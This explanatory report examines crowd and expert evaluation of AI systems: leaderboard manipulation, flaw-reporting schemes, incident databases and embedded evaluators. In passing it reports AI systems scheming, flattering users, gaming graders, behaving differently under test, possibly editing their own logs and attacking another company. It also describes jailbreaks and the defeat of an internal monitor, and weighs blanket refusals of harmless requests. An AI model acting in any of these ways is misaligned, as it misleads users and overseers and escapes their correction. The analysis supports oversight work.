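Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by secretly entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But that noise is also why choosing the higher score is misleading.

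The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

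Arena is right that new votes fix this kind of error. If a model enters with 1,000 votes that happen to rate it 20 points too high, 4,000 new votes will reduce the error to about four points. Until those votes come in, the developer can advertise the inflated rank.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions of a model and get the results privately. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. If Arena tested it before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions.

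#### Training for the voters

Developers also get data from Arena that they can use to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received about 30%.

To see how much such data might help, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. On a test made from difficult Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a rival model, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't improve. Arena objected that an AI model had judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have reacted.

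The result is still a warning about using the same crowd both to train models and to rank them. If a developer trains a model to please Arena's voters, a higher rank may mean only that the model has learned to please them. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested the flattering version of GPT-4o with the same kind of feedback it had used to train it.

#### Dishonest votes

People could also vote dishonestly to help or hurt a particular model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many fake votes this would take by adding them to a copy of Arena's roughly 1.7 million real votes.

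| Models | Fake votes needed to move one place up or down |
|---|---|
| Top five | 163 to 3,125 (fewer than 1,000 in six of eight cases) |
| Bottom five | 126 to 259 |

Even 1,000 votes are less than 0.1% of the total, but the size of the crowd offers little protection. A model's rank depends mainly on its own votes and on how close its score is to those of the models ranked next to it.

The researchers worked with Arena on defences, which include making people log in, limiting how much each account can do, blocking bots with puzzles and looking for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Arena could also publish slightly altered scores to make it easier to catch fake voters who copy the public ranking, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

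Such measures make manipulation more expensive but can't stop someone who pays many real people to vote. When the study appeared in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, though it might not have noticed them.

### Users who find biases that experts miss

In a user-led audit, people look for problems rather than rating or voting on whatever answer they happen to get. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) examined cases in which ordinary users investigated Twitter's image cropping and the algorithms behind online ratings. One user notices something odd, others suggest explanations, and people test these by trying the system themselves.

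Twitter used an algorithm to crop pictures for previews, and users found signs of racial and gender bias in the crops. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), the users' efforts inspired experts to test the algorithm more rigorously.

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) says that expert audits often miss serious problems that users quickly notice once a system is in use. *WeAudit* (2025) makes the same point about image generators. This is plausible because a small team of experts can't think of every situation in which people will use a system, and may not know the stereotypes that hurt a particular group.

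These successes show that users can find real problems, but not how many of their suspicions are wrong. Nobody seems to have counted the biases that users suspected but careful tests failed to confirm.

Sharing examples can also make a fair system look biased. Suppose 1,000 people each upload a picture of a man and a woman, and the cropping algorithm chooses between them at random. It will show the man about 500 times. If only the people who got that result post it, everyone else will see about 500 apparent examples of bias against women and none of the opposite. To rule this out, somebody has to choose the pictures in advance and count every result.

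Such a test is possible because an expert can run the same algorithm on thousands of new pictures, whereas a moderator can't repeat the original painting of the knight. A crowd that raises many false alarms can therefore still be useful if somebody tests its suspicions before acting on them. But testing takes time, so a company that receives many suspicions has to decide which ones to examine.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

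People who find a problem with an AI system can report it to the developer. The closest thing to a measurement of how good such reports are comes from an August 2024 event at DEF CON, a hacking conference. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports in two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

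A flaw had to be important, well supported and inconsistent with the model's documentation. Reviewers started with quick checks and examined a report fully only if it passed them. They sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common reason was that the participant had shown one example of a known weakness instead of a systematic failure.

A language model's answers vary, so a single bad one may just be part of its normal error rate. If a safety filter is documented as stopping 95% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 of them should expect about five to get through. Posting those five adds no new information, but 30 failures in 100 would show that the documentation was wrong.

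Participants could revise returned reports with help from the reviewers, so the number of returned reports isn't the number of invalid ones. One security engineer first submitted single examples and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. With more feedback, the engineer learned to demonstrate systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid.

Rewards also affected what people reported. The organisers introduced $50 payments for interesting single examples, alongside $500 payments for systematic flaws. Participants could then mass-produce "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and collect $50 for each. The organisers stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

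Several reports contained claims that didn't match the participant's own data. The reviewers could check this because the event's software recorded every prompt and answer. Participants therefore couldn't hide the attempts in which the model behaved well. McGregor and colleagues recommend adding a reputation system that would filter reports by how their submitters' earlier reports had turned out.

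#### One report for many companies

Outside such events, it can be hard to know where to send a report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that they ask for different information, define harm differently and don't share reports. The same flaw often affects models from several companies. Filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, and many people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

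Their solution, released in July 2026, is a website called FLARE-AI. Anyone can report a problem there by filling in six to 30 fields. The site suggests which developers, security organisations and databases should get the report, and is meant to send it to all of them. At launch it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), says that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present" and is decades behind software vulnerability reporting. It leaves for later research whether the system leads to more reports or makes them easier to sort.

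Easier reporting will probably bring in more bad reports as well as good ones. At the moment, someone with a weak report may send it to one company. If they can send it to 12 companies at once, and a reviewer at each spends 20 minutes on it, the reviewers will waste four hours in total. The companies could avoid this by sharing one review, but they would then all repeat any mistake the reviewer made.

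Companies are also widening their own programmes. SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI began inviting the public to report safety problems that don't count as ordinary security holes. These include risks from AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Its safety and security teams review the submissions, so OpenAI itself decides whether a complaint is valid.

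### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system may have caused harm. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. An entry therefore records that somebody blamed an AI system, even if nobody has proved the claim.

Anyone can submit a case to this database, and editors review it before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that the database and a similar one, AIAAIC, rely on volunteers and offer no reward. Without a reward, people have little reason to mass-produce reports, as they did for money at DEF CON, but they also have little incentive to report anything.

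*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed the AI Incident Database, which in March 2025 held 4,743 reports about 962 incidents. Roughly 80% of the reports were therefore about an incident that another report had already covered. These additional reports can still be useful, since they may add or correct details. But if editors hadn't grouped the reports by incident, anyone counting them would have overestimated the number of incidents about fivefold.

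The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58. An incident with 58 reports isn't necessarily worse than one with a single report, because journalists write more about some events than others. The popular knight painting collected more flags than the obscure AI-generated castle for a similar reason.

The database also relies on fewer people than its number of contributors suggests. Most contributors submitted only once, while a handful submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were current or former editors. Their large share may well improve quality, since editors know what belongs in the database, but it also makes the collection depend heavily on what a few people read and consider important.

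Even careful editors often can't establish what happened in an AI incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, for instance about the cause, the extent of the harm or the system's technical details. A newspaper may report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without knowing which version it was or what the user had asked.

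The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another large database, which separates incidents, where AI led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could have. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that filtering for incidents also returns items that aren't single events, such as articles about a general trend or a possible weakness.

The totals therefore can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. If a database records 200 incidents one year and 400 the next, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may have used them with the same risk per person, or newspapers may have become more interested. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much people used the systems and what share of harmful events reached the news.

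## Which lessons from policing content apply to judging AI behaviour?

The statistical lessons mostly apply. Seriously harmful AI behaviour is probably rare, so even a very accurate crowd would send in mostly false reports. But false reports should be easier to identify than false accusations against a painter, because a reviewer can often read the log of a conversation or run the same prompt again. Developers can train a model on people's verdicts, which may teach it to avoid complaints without avoiding harm.

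### Problems that probably carry over

Much of the evidence comes from disputes over AI-generated content, so applying it to AI behaviour involves some guesswork:

| Problem | Evidence from content disputes | Evidence about judging AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on surface clues | Measured: untrained readers took formal prose for AI writing | Some: OpenAI thinks that user ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering |
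| Suspicion that grows with publicity | Partly measured: popular posts seem to draw more accusations | Inference |
| Reports from only one side | True of any flag button | True of reporting forms, but not of ratings or leaderboard votes |
| Correlated errors | Estimated: r/RealOrAI did about as well as three independent judges | Inference for user reports |
| Strategic reporting | Documented, mostly in political campaigns | Observed when DEF CON paid for jailbreaks, simulated for leaderboards, inference for rival companies |
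| Low base rates | Estimated for several platforms | Inference: the rate of serious harm is unknown |

Publicity can also distort counts of AI incidents. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched transcripts that users had posted on X for signs of scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The OECD's incident monitor classified news coverage of the study as an AI incident. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), puts the study's total at nearly 700 incidents in six months. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would count those hundreds of incidents as one, and might count some of the same cases twice.

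Correlated reports are a slightly different problem when judging AI behaviour. If a thousand people report the knight after seeing the same misleading comparison, they are all judging one picture. But when a screenshot of dangerous chatbot advice goes viral and a thousand people try the prompt, each of them gets a new answer. If most of them also get dangerous advice, the failure is real. But if only the people who got dangerous advice send reports, reviewers also need to know how many people tried the prompt.

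A company could file false reports against a competitor, and campaigners could do the same to a chatbot they think is politically biased. *FLARE-AI*, which describes the website that sends one report to many companies, acknowledges that people could abuse such a system if it lacks proper access controls. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company filing false reports against a rival.

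### Three hundred true reports among 100,000 false ones

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and one in 100,000 is seriously harmful. Suppose also that users report 30% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Reported | 300 | about 100,000 |
| Not reported | 700 | about 99.9 million |

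Only about 0.3% of the reports are correct, even though these users are 300 times as likely to report a harmful conversation as a harmless one. The equivalent ratio was about 31 for Russell and colleagues' expert readers and 2.4 for r/RealOrAI.

A report isn't enough to establish that a conversation was harmful, but reports make harmful conversations much easier to find. A reviewer would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations to find a harmful one, compared with about 334 reported ones.

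The number of reports is also a poor measure of how dangerous the chatbot is. If alarming news stories made people three times as likely to report a harmless conversation, the total would roughly triple even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

The result depends heavily on what counts as seriously harmful. If a looser definition covered one conversation in 1,000 and the reporting rates stayed the same, about 23% of the reports would be correct. A company that publishes the precision of its reports therefore needs to publish its definition too.

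### What the second review must achieve

Now suppose trained reviewers read every report and recognise 90% of the harmful conversations, so they uphold 270 of the 300 true reports. The precision of their decisions depends on how many of the 100,000 false reports they also uphold:

| Share of false reports wrongly upheld | False reports upheld | Precision of upheld reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 5% |
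| 1% | 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.27% | 270 | 50% |
| 0.03% | 30 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision, the reviewers can wrongly uphold only about one in 3,300 false reports. They might manage this for a verifiable claim, such as whether the chatbot said a lethal dose was safe, but it's hard to imagine them managing it when judging whether an answer was manipulative.

Reviewing the reports would also take about 8,400 hours, at five minutes per report. If the 100 million conversations took place in a single week, that would be full-time work for about 240 people.

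A software filter would help. Suppose it discards 95% of the false reports and keeps 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 5,000 false reports and 270 true ones, which 50 people could read in a week at 20 minutes each. If they uphold 90% of the true reports and 1% of the false ones, they will have upheld 243 true reports and 50 false ones, a precision of 83%.

This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, which is optimistic. The false reports that get past the filter look the most like real harm, so people will probably misjudge more of them too. If the reviewers wrongly upheld 10% of those reports instead of 1%, precision would fall to about a third.

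Even a perfect review can't find the 700 harmful conversations that nobody reported. With the filter, the whole process would identify only 24% of the serious harm.

### Reading logs and rerunning prompts

A company's log of a conversation can settle questions that a user's screenshot can't, such as whether the user had earlier told the chatbot to play a villain. A painter accused of using AI has to produce drafts, but when someone accuses a chatbot of behaving dangerously, the developer usually has the best evidence and may not want to confirm the accusation.

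Privacy makes it difficult to give outsiders the evidence they need to check a complaint about an AI's behaviour. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic gave three outside research groups privacy-protected, aggregate findings from real conversations to study. Such findings may be enough to study how people use a chatbot, but not to decide whether a particular complaint is true.

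Logs may not always be trustworthy either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. It wants developers to treat the tools that log AI systems' actions as critical to security. A system that can edit its own logs could falsify the evidence, much as an artist accused of using AI could create drafts after the accusation.

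Rerunning a prompt is a good check only if the reviewer uses the same system. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey ask for only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

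Reviewers can also miss rare failures when they rerun a prompt. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a reviewer who tries the prompt 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The reviewer would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A reviewer who can't reproduce a problem shouldn't assume that the user made it up.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Apollo tests AI systems for scheming, so it is interested in models that might deliberately hide something. But a difference between the test and ordinary use could make a true report look false even if the model isn't deliberately hiding anything.

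### Who pays for a mistake?

An artist can lose commissions and friends over a false accusation. False accusations against a chatbot can also harm people. The developer may lose customers, and if it responds by making the model more cautious, users may lose help they needed. These harms are a reason not to act on much weaker evidence just because a chatbot has no career to lose.

Suppose the developer makes the chatbot refuse a whole category of medical questions. This prevents 600 of the 1,000 harmful conversations but also blocks 60,000 harmless ones, or 100 for each harmful one prevented. By the same rule as for removing a post, the change is worthwhile only if a harmful conversation is at least 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may well be true if the conversation would have led to a fatal overdose, but not if the chatbot would only have been rude.

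The developer will probably hear less about the 60,000 refusals. A form for reporting harm caused by the AI has no obvious place to complain that it was too careful, and most people will just look elsewhere. Reports can therefore push a developer towards caution for the same reason that flags push a moderator towards removal. It's unclear how strong this effect is, since developers have other reasons to be cautious but want customers to find their models useful.

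A wrong decision about a model affects many more people than a wrong forum ban, but it can be easier to reverse. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. Moderators can reverse a ban, but they can't make everyone who saw the accusation forget it.

### Models that learn what judges notice

Writers who stop using dashes to avoid accusations are adapting to their judges. Training can adapt a model to its judges much more thoroughly, because it repeatedly rewards whatever the judges approve of.

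Apollo's announcement cites research on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and software rewards the high-scoring ones. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. The finding concerns graders in training, so applying it to complaints from the public is an inference.

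To see what could go wrong, divide the 1,000 harmful conversations into 400 with obvious harm, such as threats, and 600 with subtle harm, such as plausible but dangerous advice. Users report 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The developer then trains the model to avoid the kinds of answer that people report, which eliminates 90% of the obvious harm and none of the subtle harm:

| | Before training | After training |
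|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful conversations | 400 | 40 |
| Subtly harmful conversations | 600 | 600 |
| True reports | 300 | 84 |

Harm falls by 36%, but true reports fall by 72%, so the model looks much safer than it is, even though it hasn't become any better at hiding harm. If training also made some obvious harm subtle, the number of reports would be even more misleading.

A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some judges out of training and using them only to check the result. Those judges also need to judge differently from the crowd, which the users who tried out the flattering version of GPT-4o did not.

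### What crowds can do that experts can't

Users have found biases that expert audits missed. Outside reporters are also independent of the developer and, as *FLARE-AI* points out, can cover more ground faster.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports from the people a system affects and using them to evaluate the system as a whole. A patient who reports one bad answer from a chatbot can't tell whether it treats a particular group badly, but someone with many patients' reports can.

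A small team also can't read enough conversations to find rare harm by chance. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. In that time, the same team could have read about 27,500 random conversations, at 200 per person per working day. At the harm rate assumed above, it would probably have found no serious harm among them.

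Anyone can post a transcript without a company's permission, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues could search for scheming without access to any company's internal systems. That independence matters most when the developer would prefer not to discover or disclose a problem.

People choose which AI conversations to post, and they are more likely to choose strange or alarming ones. These transcripts are a good place to start an investigation, but like the totals in incident databases, they can't show by themselves how common a problem is or whether it is growing.

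### What experts with access can do that crowds can't

The public sees only the models that a company releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise before release, while the company is using a model internally. For instance, a model whose goals differ from its developers' (a misaligned model) might tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs.

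Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Public users would have had even less chance of catching it.

A few specialists can achieve a lot with the right access. According to METR's list of publications, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found others in a similar exercise at Anthropic. An ordinary user couldn't have tried this, because the public has no access to these systems.

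In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

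The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and data, with "employee-like" access | Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose this and how it affected the findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
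| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

#### How independent are they?

Unlike a user with a screenshot, these evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce isn't taking payment, and its complete findings will go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

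Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep an accurate warning out of Apollo's report. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

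In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said these arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

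Giving an outside assessor broad access doesn't let the public check its conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

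Experts can also be unsure what the evidence means. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. If everyone on a team sees the same data and talks to the same employees, they may all make the same mistake.

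AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for companies to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and for evaluators to be free to share where their conclusions differ. This is similar to adding different kinds of judges to a crowd instead of more people who think alike. However, a second team will add little if the company shows both teams the same selection of evidence.

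### Crowds find leads, reviewers decide

The two approaches complement each other because crowds can search far more conversations than experts can, and experts with access can check what the crowd finds. Existing projects have already done parts of this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used public transcripts to find leads, and reviewers at the DEF CON event judged participants' claims against recorded prompts and answers.

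*FLARE-AI* shows how the first stage could work. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, so people don't have to work out whether theirs qualifies. Users then say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next and where the report should go. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the site directs the user to the appropriate authorities instead of taking the report, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

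The reviewers could first group reports about the same problem. If 5,000 reports concern one viral prompt, a few reviewers can run that prompt many times instead of reading every complaint. Grouping also makes mass reporting less effective, because a campaign produces one large group instead of thousands of apparently separate problems.

But reviewers shouldn't always start with the largest group of reports. That would repeat the mistake of examining the popular knight before the obscure AI-generated castle. A fault in a chatbot's Somali medical advice may produce three reports, while an embarrassing joke in English produces thousands. Reviewers could put the most serious alleged harms first and set aside some time for randomly chosen small groups.

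People who work for a developer, or who discovered a flaw while breaking its terms of use, may report only if they can stay anonymous. Only three of the 12 systems in *FLARE-AI*'s survey allow this. *FLARE-AI* doesn't require people to identify themselves, but reviewers can't give more weight to reliable reporters if reports are anonymous. Reviewers could instead check whether they can reproduce the problem, which works for a faulty prompt but less well for a one-off event.

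For serious cases, the final decision shouldn't rest with the developer alone. Embedded evaluators could be well placed to make it if their agreements let them read the relevant logs. In July 2026, METR proposed how outside researchers could investigate AI misbehaviour after an incident, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

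### What the scheme should publish

A company could easily announce that it had received 100,000 reports and resolved 98% of them. That would reveal almost nothing about accuracy, because it could reach 98% by rejecting nearly everything. These figures would be more useful:

| Measurement | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Conversations, reports and distinct problems | Count each separately, with the definition of serious harm |
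| Precision of upheld reports | Have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample |
| Recall of the review | Add test cases with known answers to the queue |
| Harm that nobody reported | Compare the reports with a separate way of finding harm |
| Agreement between reviewers | Have two people judge the same case without seeing each other's verdict |
| Differences between groups | Break down the error rates by language and type of user |
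| Side effects of a fix | Measure how often the model refuses harmless requests before and after |
| Withheld evidence | List the access requests and redactions that affected the conclusions |

Checking a random sample of rejected reports is a poor way to measure recall when harm is rare. In the example without the software filter, the reviewers wrongly reject 30 true reports along with nearly 100,000 false ones. Someone who re-examined 1,000 rejected reports would probably find none of the 30. Adding 200 known harmful cases to the queue works much better. If the reviewers uphold 180 of them, their recall is about 90%, give or take four percentage points, provided the test cases are about as hard to judge as real ones.

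Unreported harm is harder to measure, but two separate searches can give a rough estimate. Suppose the review confirms 270 harmful conversations from user reports. Monitoring software independently leads to 400 confirmed cases, including 108 of the 270. User reports therefore caught 27% of the cases the software found. If they caught the same share of all harmful conversations, the total is 270/0.27, or about 1,000. The true number will be higher if users and the software both tend to notice the obvious cases, which seems likely.

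Evaluators have begun to publish the last item in the table. METR's assessment lists the important evidence it could discuss and the important evidence it couldn't. Transluce has promised to report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.
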